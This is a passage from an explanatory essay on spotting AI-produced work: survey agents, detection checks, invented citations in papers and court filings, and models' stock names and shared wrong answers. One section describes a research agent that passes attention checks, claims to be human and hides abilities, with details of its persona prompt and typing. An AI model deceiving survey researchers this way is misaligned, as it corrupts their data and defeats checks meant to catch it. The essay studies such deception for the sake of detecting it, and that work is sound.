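| 17 (conservation of matter) | 48.4% | 97.9% | Right | 2.0 |

No single answer here would justify an accusation. Someone who missed questions 7 and 15 and got 16 and 17 right would have a combined ratio of about 130 if the answers were independent, but they probably aren't, since a chatbot that gets one diagram question wrong will often get the next one wrong too.

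The study doesn't establish whether this gap persists in newer models, because the results for each question pool all six chatbots. The newer three scored much higher than the older three, so the wrong answers to questions 7 and 15 could come mostly from the older ones. Zeinfeld and colleagues also warn that the newer models' training data may have included some of the questions.

Person-fit statistics can't detect a chatbot that answers every question correctly. A perfect answer sheet has no missed easy questions and no unexpectedly solved hard ones, so G is zero, as it was for Ann. A single mistake adds little evidence, because a strong student with a 98% chance of getting each of 22 questions right still has a 36% chance of missing at least one. The high score may look odd beside the student's supervised work, which is a reason to ask about the student's performance, but that comparison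 doesn't depend on errors.

### A survey agent that passes the checks

Most survey questions have no right answer, so researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "strongly agree", to catch people who click without reading. They now worry that AI agents, programs that use a language model to operate websites by themselves, could fill in surveys to earn money or distort a poll.

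Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent with OpenAI's o4-mini. A prompt of about 500 words gave it a persona with an age, education, income and home state. The agent kept a record of its answers to keep later ones consistent, and it typed one key at a time, with plausible typos and corrections. Its personas with the least education misspelled words more than three times as often as those with a college degree.

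Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks 300 times each. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17. It also hid abilities that few people have, declining 97.7% of the time when asked to do things like solve a calculus problem, write code in Fortran or quote the US Constitution exactly.

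An attention check can still provide evidence, but mostly in the opposite direction to the one researchers want. In a later test by Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, people passed 86% of the attention checks. If that rate applied to Westwood's checks, an agent would be only 1.16 times as likely as a person to pass one, whereas a person would be about 84 times as likely as an agent to fail one.

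The agent named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, and its scores ranged from 30% for personas who hadn't finished high school to 95.5% for those with postgraduate degrees. Westwood acknowledged that the overall figure was unrealistically high and might reveal that the respondent was an agent. Another weakness was that the agent never agreed with two of the statements on a scale that measures people's appetite for chaos, probably because of the model's safety training.

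In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon, who works for Prolific, argues that the threat is overblown. Gordon points to the agent's answers about state capitals and to how uniformly it refused difficult tasks, and objects that Westwood never compared the agent with real people. That is a serious gap, though Gordon doesn't give a human rate for state capitals either.

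Another sentence in the prompt might well have fixed the answers about state capitals. Gordon replies that a real-world fraudster wouldn't be able to adjust the prompt to remove such clues. That seems right for a fraudster who can't know which answers looked suspicious, but less so once researchers have published the list.

### Wrong answers or unusual behaviour

In *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), Prolific compared seven ways of detecting AI agents. Four commercial agents and one that Prolific had built to avoid detection each took a survey 25 times. The last column divides the share of agents flagged by the share of people flagged.

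| Check | What it examines | Agents flagged | People flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual illusions | Answers | 100% | 29% | 3.4 |
| Attention checks | Answers | 32% | 14% | 2.3 |
| Consistency between answers | Answers | 30% | 15% | 2.0 |
| Questions too hard for most people | Answers | 47% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Mouse tracking | Behaviour | 94% | 4% | 24 |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | Behaviour | 96% | 7% | 14 |
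| Prolific's own checker | Behaviour and signs of automation | 100% | 0% | No false positives to divide by |

The behavioural checks worked much better than the checks for wrong or inconsistent answers. People averaged 85 mouse movements per page, for example, while most agents made between 6 and 10. These signals aren't errors, and a researcher who has only the finished answers can't use them. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, a 2026 comparison of people and three agents on 30 tasks, makes the same claim in its title.

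Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a checker from Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants, identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and misjudged none of the 124 completed by people. Prolific has an obvious interest in this result, and Westwood, who had declined to collaborate on the study, objected that outside researchers couldn't verify it because they had no access to the checker. Even if the reported figures are correct, finding no mistakes among 124 people is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 2.4%.

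The study's larger sample is more reassuring about false positives. The checker flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, so even if every flag was wrong, its false positive rate there was below roughly 1%. At a 13th company, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16% of 400 responses. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Gordon therefore concluded that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots rather than language models.

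Estimates of the problem's size vary widely. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) found that 6% to 41% of online participants failed their AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, which may explain much of the disagreement.

A check that catches one AI agent often misses another. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents take a survey 40 times each. A check that logged attempts to paste text caught two commercial agents every time but never caught the other seven. On a question showing a picture that resembled a famous optical illusion but wasn't one, the agents' failure rates ranged from 0% to 43%. Free-text answers separated agents from people better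 than timing or ratings did. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) also found that different models fail different attention checks.

Picture-based traps can work much better than this. Affonso (2026), in *Brief Commentary*, devised six that caught 97.1% of 526 agents and wrongly flagged 4.1% of 1,007 people, a likelihood ratio of about 24. Affonso also tested 34 models released over two years and found that newer models did not do steadily better, because each new design removed some weaknesses and introduced others. Researchers who use such traps will have to keep testing them on current agents.

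### Single-question tests for bots

Earlier researchers had hoped to identify a bot with one well-chosen question. In *Bot or Human?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) proposed tasks that people found easy and models found hard, such as counting a letter in a random string, spelling a word after swapping some letters for others, or recognising a picture made of keyboard characters. They also proposed the reverse, such as multiplying four-digit numbers within ten seconds, where a good answer would suggest a bot.

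The ten people who tried the counting task got every answer right, while GPT-4 got 21% right. A wrong count was therefore strong evidence of a bot, and a person was nearly five times as likely as GPT-4 to count correctly. But when Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to write a short program, it got 100% on counting, letter-swapping and two other text tasks, so a correct answer no longer helped to distinguish a person from a bot.

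In 2023 a person had to tell the model to write the program. Many chatbots and agents can now do so without being told, so these text questions no longer work against capable ones. GPT-4 failed on the pictures made of characters even with code, and GPT-4o could manage only the simplest. These results are weak evidence about agents in late 2026, which could convert the characters into an image and examine that instead.

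A bot can pass a check that uses questions too hard for people by responding as if it couldn't answer them. Westwood's agent did this nearly every time, and such questions had the lowest likelihood ratio of any check in Prolific's test.

People also fail tests that are supposed to be easy. In *Are You Human?* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky, 2024), people passed 78% of the simple challenges and models passed 22%, so a model was only about 3.5 times as likely as a person to fail one. The researchers also found that many of their human participants were using language models to do the tasks, which makes the human pass rate hard to interpret.

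### Cognitive-bias questions

The best recent results again come from combining several answers. *Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) used 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, the systematic ways people's judgements depart from logic or statistics. One is whether a roulette wheel that has just landed on blue four times in a row will next land on red or blue. Another is how many different two-person committees ten people can form.

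Dgani and colleagues collected answers from 914 people, 12 models and a copy of the answer-choosing part of Westwood's agent. They trained a standard classifier on the answers alone, not timing or mouse movements, and always tested it on a model excluded from its training data. The average AUC was 0.993, and for Westwood's agent it was 0.983. The classifier did about as well with the three most informative questions as with all 11.

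At a threshold that caught 95% of the AI respondents, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.3% of the human ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 73. If 1% of respondents were AI, about 42% of the flags would be correct. The classifier is therefore accurate enough for cleaning up a dataset, but not for accusing a participant of fraud.

This signal has not weakened with newer models so far. A classifier trained only on nine older models still had an AUC of 0.991 when tested on ChatGPT 6 Astra, Claude 5.0 Opus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. This is probably because much of the signal comes from human error. For example, a model can calculate that the answer to the committee question is 45, but many people would probably guess wrong. Improving the model doesn't remove that difference and may even increase it.

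However, most of the models in the study were not imitating people. Westwood's agent was, but its prompt contained no advice about these questions. Someone who had the questions and the usual human answers could program an agent to make the same mistakes as people, in the same proportions. Dgani and colleagues suggest rotating questions from a larger pool and varying the wording, which would make such preparation harder.

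## Invented references in papers and court filings

An examiner knows the right answer to every exam question, but most claims in an essay or a legal brief take much longer to check. References are an exception because anyone can search a library database to see whether the cited document exists. Invented references are probably the most thoroughly measured mistake that language models make in real documents, and they have got many people into trouble.

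### Why models invent references

Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays also applies to invented references. A model easily learns the format of a reference, but its training text may contain the details of a particular paper only a few times. It can still produce surnames common in the field, a plausible title and a journal that publishes such work.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references on topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and searched three databases for nearly 70,000 of them. The databases had no good match for 11.4% of the references from the best model and 56.8% from the worst. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work than when asked for foundational work. When Naser asked the questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained one. A document can therefore contain AI-generated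 prose but no invented references because the user never asked for references.

Newer models still invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of the answers named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time. None of the models could search the web, so these rates may not apply to chatbots that can.

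Fifty of the removed references were made-up references that had appeared in print. The references the models invented hardly resembled them, with an average title similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. An investigator who suspects that a chatbot invented a reference therefore can't expect to confirm it by asking a chatbot the same question. By contrast, models reproduced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" exactly.

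### How to check a reference list

Checking by hand is slow, so researchers use software to find suspicious references and then examine those. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, did this for 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). One program extracted the reference lists from the PDF files, and another parsed each of the 741,656 references into fields such as author, title and year. The researchers kept the references that seemed to cite these conferences or arXiv, a server for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), and compared their titles with several databases. They scored each comparison as:

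similarity = 1 − d / L

Here d is the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. If no title in the databases scored at least 0.9, the reference became a candidate for checking by hand.

A real paper can fail this test if a database lists its title incorrectly. Sakai and colleagues found one called "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks", which the search engine Semantic Scholar listed without the last three words. An author who copied that entry would cite a title of 60 characters instead of 86, for a similarity of 1 − 26/86, or about 0.70. The software would flag the citation even though the paper exists. A citation with a real title and invented authors would score 1 and pass.

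The software produced 4,104 candidates in 2,950 papers. After searching the web for them, the researchers concluded that 295 papers contained at least one invented reference, 20 of them from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Only 5.5% of the papers with a single candidate had an invented reference, compared with 61% of those with four and all ten of those with nine or more.

The proportion of false alarms was similar in the computing-education literature. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, narrowed 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 to 464 candidates. Manual searches confirmed that 30 of these, in 14 papers, were invented. Thirteen were entirely false, and 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least one false author. One gave the correct title, venue and identifier of a real paper but credited it to three prominent researchers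 who had not written it.

All 30 invented references appeared in papers from 2025 and 2026, although the search went back to 2021. This is some of the best evidence that people rarely invent references without AI, but it comes from one small field, and the researchers counted only references they could prove were invented.

Without a manual check, software can mistake genuine references for invented ones. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models were "phantoms". In November, İlter (2026) withdrew the figure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, reporting that none of the 939 flagged references was invented. The software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made genuine identifiers look false, and it had extracted nothing from 16 of the papers.

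İlter then reread the lists from the authors' source files and found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Two papers contained 11 of them. The first automated pass had classed only five of the 13 as missing or as having another work's identifier, and the rest as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. Two of the invented references gave the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so looking up the number would have seemed to confirm them.

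### Measuring the excess

Nobody could inspect every doubtful reference in the whole scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided having to by comparing the rate of untraceable references before and after ChatGPT. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, in four steps:

- They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, another catalogue of research, which matched 95.1% of references.
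- They used GPT-4o-mini to discard entries that weren't academic references, such as news articles. This left 2.33% unmatched.
- They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
- They looked up the rest in Google Scholar and counted whatever they still couldn't verify as unmatched.

Some real references always fail such a search because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases. The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues took it as the baseline for ordinary error. They attributed the increase since then to AI:

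excess = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before ChatGPT

The table gives their estimates for August 2025, the last month in their data.

| Collection | Contents | Excess, as a share of references | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
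| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that the trends continued to December, they estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections.

The evidence that AI is responsible comes partly from timing. The unmatched rate rose sharply in 2023 and fastest from mid-2024, which Zhao and colleagues suggest may reflect the arrival of AI tools that search for literature. Research areas whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had a larger excess (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more of these signs. The estimate depends on the ordinary error rate staying constant. If the databases have fallen behind with the newest papers, or authors now cite more obscure sources, some of the excess is not due to AI, but these changes probably wouldn't explain the link with AI writing.

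The method also misses some invented references. It checks only titles, so it overlooks a real title with false authors. The Google Scholar step accepts a title that several other papers have cited, so an invented reference can pass once enough papers have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such references.

An excess of unmatched references, like the rise in flagged court complaints, describes a population and can't show which references are invented. Suppose 0.5% of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.8% do now. Out of 10,000 references, 80 are now unmatched, compared with 50 at the earlier rate, so AI probably invented about 30. If an editor picked one of the 80 at random, the probability that AI invented it would be 37.5%, and accusing the author would more likely than not be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues account for this limit when they compare authors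 by giving each unmatched reference a probability of being AI-made, which depends on when the citing paper appeared.

The invented references were also spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most affected papers therefore don't look fraudulent at a glance.

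### One paper in 277

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) did identify individual papers in a different audit, which covered open-access papers in PubMed Central and appeared as *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

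*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares this audit with Zhao and colleagues' study. Both found a steep rise, but the *Lancet* letter counted 4,046 invented references over more than three years, about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, the codes that identify individual publications, so they missed invented references without one. They counted a reference as fabricated only if the code's record didn't match it and its title was missing from the major databases. Zhao and colleagues counted every unmatched title above the baseline, so their total includes invented references without codes, but also any ordinary errors that have become more common since 2022. The *Lancet*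 figures are more useful for showing the tenfold rise than how common the problem is.

### What an invented reference shows about the rest of a paper

An invented reference is good evidence that somebody cited a source without opening it. Like ChatGPT's tracking tag, it is weaker evidence that AI wrote the surrounding text, since the author may have asked a chatbot only for the bibliography.

An author who cites an invented reference may not have used a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from ACL 2024. At least two papers cite it, possibly because someone copied the entry by hand or imported it with reference-management software. In another case, a wrong arXiv number for a real paper had spread to hundreds of later citations. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue that an invented reference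 doesn't prove AI use and shouldn't lead to automatic penalties. The *Lancet* letter also lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as possible sources.

Several invented references in one paper are harder to explain by copying than one is. Topaz and colleagues describe a paper on urinary-diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. One bad database entry is very unlikely to explain all 18, but they shouldn't count as independent pieces of evidence, because a single request to a chatbot could have produced them all.

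Invented references also cast doubt on the other references in a paper. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references tended to credit well-known researchers, and that the real references in affected papers also favored such researchers more than those in similar papers did. AI may therefore have suggested some of the real references too. An editor who finds one invented reference has good reason to check the whole list, and a weaker reason to suspect the argument or the data.

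In biomedicine, knowing that AI helped with a paper may not be very useful. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed such signs by the end of 2025. If that is right, the probability that AI helped to write a paper is about 89% before anyone reads the references. An invented reference can raise it a little, but it mainly shows that the authors were careless with the output.

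Audits have found no invented references in most AI-assisted papers. If 89% of papers are AI-assisted and one in 277 has a detected invented reference, then at most about one AI-assisted paper in 250 has one. A clean bibliography would give a likelihood ratio of about 0.996, so it is almost no evidence that the authors worked without AI.

Ordinary review removes few of these errors. When Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Maxim Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers flagged in the *Lancet* audit remained uncorrected. For now, most of the evidence remains available after publication, mainly because few people look for it.

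### Invented cases in court

The best-known early court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Castel attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the opinion as an example, and that Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, both imported its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

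Damien Charlotin's database, which the Stanford researchers used to calibrate their estimates, shows how common such incidents have become. It contained 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it had more than 2,000, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

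These totals don't give an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It therefore omits invented cases that nobody noticed, as well as filings with no invented material. The growth in the totals could reflect more inventions, more checking by judges and opposing lawyers, or both.

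The database also doesn't show that AI was responsible in every case. In a copy from May 2026, the column for the AI tool usually reads "Implied", which means that the court inferred it. Lee's British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI. According to UNC Law Library, the warning in the legal database Westlaw describes such citations as "likely generated by AI tools", while the new warning in Lexis describes them only as "unverifiable".

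Charlotin's entries show how judges infer that AI was used. An Israeli judge wrote that it was unclear how else a reference to a fictional judgment could arise. A brief in Hawaii cited a nonexistent case, *Greenspan v. Greenspan*, with volume and page numbers that belonged to other, real cases. A Mississippi court became suspicious because the fake cases fitted the argument unusually well. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court had separate evidence because the petition's pages carried the label of MobiOffice, office software with a built-in AI assistant. The label alone would have shown only that the lawyer used MobiOffice, not that the lawyer used its AI assistant.

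The Israeli judge reasoned as if people almost never make such errors. That may be close to right for a detailed, fictitious judgment, though nobody seems to have measured it. People do get page numbers and dates wrong, and a dishonest litigant could make up a case without AI.

It can also be hard to tell what counts as using AI. In a 2025 English case, a former solicitor had cited at least 27 cases that the other side couldn't find. The solicitor denied using AI and claimed to have found the cases through Google. The High Court didn't need to decide whether AI was used to strike out the appeal, because citing cases without checking that they exist was an abuse whatever their source. The denial could conceivably have been sincere, since search engines now display AI-written answers. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a post on the Irish blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a *Guardian*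 report about a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer in an internet search.

The person who signs a filing may not know that AI contributed to it. In a 2025 Utah case, an unlicensed law clerk got a fake citation from ChatGPT, and the lawyers who filed the petition said they hadn't known AI was used. An invented case can therefore be strong evidence that somebody used AI without showing who did. Courts usually punish the failure to check citations, which is easier to prove and is arguably the real offence.

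### Reference checkers

Software for checking references is now widely available. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free lookup tool on its website CourtListener. Hicks, writing for the organisation, says developers can use a related service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source program that takes about eight minutes per document and is also meant to check whether each case supports the text. Its developers tested it on 26 filings that contained false citations.

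Academic reference lists are harder to check because papers appear in thousands of venues and formats. Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents, after verifying by hand that 33 were problematic and 71 were sound.

| Checker | Problematic references flagged | Sound references flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 2.2 |
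| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 2.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 1.9 |
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 1.9 |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 0.97 |

A flag from any of these checkers is weak evidence, and one from HalRef is worthless on these figures, though its developer designed it for a single conference format. The problem is much worse where invented references are rare. If RefChecker performed this way on İlter's 9,012 references, it would catch nearly all of the 13 invented ones and wrongly flag about 4,600 real papers. However, the test used only three documents, and cleaner input would reduce the false alarms, since some come from errors in reading PDFs.

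Checkers are still useful for deciding which references a person should look at. *CiteAnchor* (2026) reports that two large AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, used automated checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers. Naser built a classifier that needs only the text of the reference, not a database. Its AUC was 0.876, or 0.834 on models missing from its training data, which is good enough to decide which references to look up first.

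Authors can use the same tools before sharing a document. Someone who runs a brief through CourtListener can delete every invented case in a few minutes and keep the rest of the AI-generated text. False alarms matter less to an author than to an editor deciding whether to accuse someone, because the author can replace any doubtful reference. As more authors check, the remaining invented references will increasingly come from people who don't, and will be even weaker evidence of how many others use AI.

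The errors that survive a check are less distinctive. Hicks notes that a lookup tool can't detect when a real case is cited for a point it doesn't support, because that takes a careful reading. Lawyers and scholars working without AI also make this mistake, so it is much weaker evidence of AI than a case that doesn't exist. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. Lawyers who comply will remove invented cases before a judge can see them, whether or not AI wrote the brief.

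## Telling one model from another by its mistakes

An invented reference can show that someone used a chatbot, but it seldom shows which one, because the details change from one attempt to the next. But when users ask for a fictional expert, a model often gives the same few names, and the most common names differ between companies' models.

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured how often this happens. They sent sets of 30 prompts to nine versions of Claude, a range of GPT versions and one version of Gemini. One set asked for a single made-up expert, such as a marine biologist, and another asked for a pair. The table gives the highest rate for any version in each family.

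| Family | Commonest expert | Rate | Usual partner | Rate as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | None | None |

A stock name is only a habit of style in a novel, but it becomes an error when a page presents the person as real. For example, a Spanish-language website about volcanoes introduced Dr Elena Vasquez and Dr Marcus Chen as members of its expert team. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a company that claimed to offer human medical research and named Elena Vasquez as its founder. The company removed her from its site after the outlet reported that the research was AI-generated.

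### How far a name narrows the search

The rates also vary between versions of the same family. This table gives the number of answers, out of 30, that contained the names.

| Claude version, oldest first | Elena Vasquez (one expert requested) | Vasquez and Chen together (two requested) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 20 | 7 |
| Opus 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 |
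| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 7 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 1 |

The counts don't support 404 Media's claim that papers listing Elena Vasquez as an author probably came from Claude Sonnet 4. The nine versions produced the name 64 times, and only 20 of those came from Sonnet 4. If all nine had written equal numbers of texts, and no other source used the name, a text containing it would have a 31% probability of coming from Sonnet 4. The probability would be higher if people used Sonnet 4 more than the other versions, but nobody has published usage numbers.

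Seeing both names is somewhat more informative than seeing one. Across the nine versions, the names appeared together in 26 of 270 answers, about twice as often as they would if each appeared independently. For Sonnet 4 alone, they appeared together 7 times against an expected 5.4, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Thirty prompts are too few to distinguish similar rates, and the zero for Sonnet 4.6 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Brzozowski and Chung describe the decline as active suppression by the developer, but they have no direct evidence that the change was deliberate. New training data could shift a default name unintentionally. The name Elena Vasquez had already replaced an earlier default, Elena Rodriguez. It was as frequent in Opus 4.5 as in Opus 4, which came out about six months earlier.

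The evidence from the web is weaker. Brzozowski and Chung collected 515 pages for the Claude pair, and 89% of the search results showed both names. But they had searched for the two names together, so that figure mostly reflects the search terms. Real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen exist, as the researchers acknowledge. The names can also spread without a chatbot. A testimonial box on Framer, a marketplace for website designs, comes with a sample quotation from Elena Vasquez, so a site owner who forgets to replace it publishes her name by accident.

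A comparison with ordinary surnames is more useful. On ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers, the monthly number of pages combining two of the suspect surnames reached 62 in April 2026. Pages combining control surnames, such as Ramirez and Weber, stayed between 2 and 11 a month. Part of the gap may come from unequal searching, because the researchers collected three pages of results by default for each suspect query but only one for each control. The surnames from all three model families surged together in December 2025, regardless of when the models were released, so they are poor clues to when a particular model was in use.

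The best evidence comes from a search for journal titles instead of the names. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two titles that they had seen beside the suspect authors and that matched no registered journal. They identified 1,655 suspect records. These were listed as published from 2020 to 2023, but 99% had received their permanent identifiers in March or April 2026.

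Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author in these records, which is a success for the method, but a search for her name would have found only 77 of them, or 4.7%. Liam Chen came second with 74, and that name was not a known default of any model. The false journals and dates are strong evidence that the records were fabricated, and the names add a weak clue that Claude may have produced some of them.

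Michał Brzozowski told 404 Media that attribution by name might not stay accurate for long. Text containing these names is now all over the internet, and every company that trains on web pages will collect it.

### Story words that models share

Models from different companies have much in common. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving four models five variants of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words: three names, seven occupations (including "clockmaker" and "librarian"), and "lighthouse".

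The table shows how often four of the words appeared per million words of text. OLMo is a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The last column covers 272,600 stories people posted on Reddit.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 1.3 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 2.8 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.03 |
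| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 3.0 |

Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between models, which is true of the list as a whole but not of the names. The name "Mara" is a clue to which model wrote a story, at least among these four. The word "lighthouse" is a clue that a story is AI-generated, since it appeared in 51.2% of the AI stories and 0.09% of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of nearly 600. That ratio applies only to stories written with almost no instructions. If a user asks for a story about a bank robbery, it probably won't include a lighthouse.

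An investigator who relies on the wrong study can still draw the wrong conclusion from the names. Brzozowski and Chung link Elara Voss to GPT, but "Elara" was about 60 times as frequent in OLMo's stories as in GPT-5.4-Mini's. The prompts differed, and the surname may be more specific than the first name. Even so, "Elara" alone would be weak evidence that GPT wrote a story.

The shared words probably come from shared training material. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo's training data, which is public, and found that the words were rare on the web and in published novels. They were more common in the example stories from later stages of training, although only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained one. Hamilton and Mimno think other companies probably used similar data. If so, the lighthouse resembles "vegetative electron microscopy", which several companies' models repeat because they learned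 from the same text.

Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found the same overlap in plots. Stories from ten models were consistently more similar to each other than human stories were, which makes it easier to recognize a story as AI-generated but harder to identify which model wrote it.

A user can also change the character names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied 44,782 stories from 20 models. On average, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Forbidding each model's 20 most common names cut the figure to about 1.6%, but new defaults appeared, such as "Hemlock" for Google's Gemma.

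A more elaborate method cut the figure to 0.4%. The model proposes several sets of names, and a program steers the choice away from overused ones. An investigator with a list of known names would miss most stories written this way. The investigator would also need a different list for each language, because the most common names in English, Spanish, French and German overlap very little.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

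Multiple-choice tests allow a much broader comparison than names do, because hundreds of models have answered the same questions. Researchers leave out the right answers, as examiners do when they look for copying. The measure is:

agreement when both are wrong = questions where both chose the same wrong answer / questions both got wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, for every pair of models on two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models and four options per question, wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On the second, which had 349 models and up to ten options per question, they matched 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance.

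Random guessing underestimates how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance, because models, like exam candidates, choose some wrong answers more often than others. Some models also tend to pick certain answer letters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore compares the mistakes of GPT-4.1 and Claude with shuffled versions that keep each model's mix of wrong answers.

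A preference for certain answer letters doesn't seem to explain most of the agreement. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that this preference was the largest shared pattern across 24 models after overall skill, but that it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passages and with the options in random order. On three of the questions, GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, wherever that answer appeared among the options.

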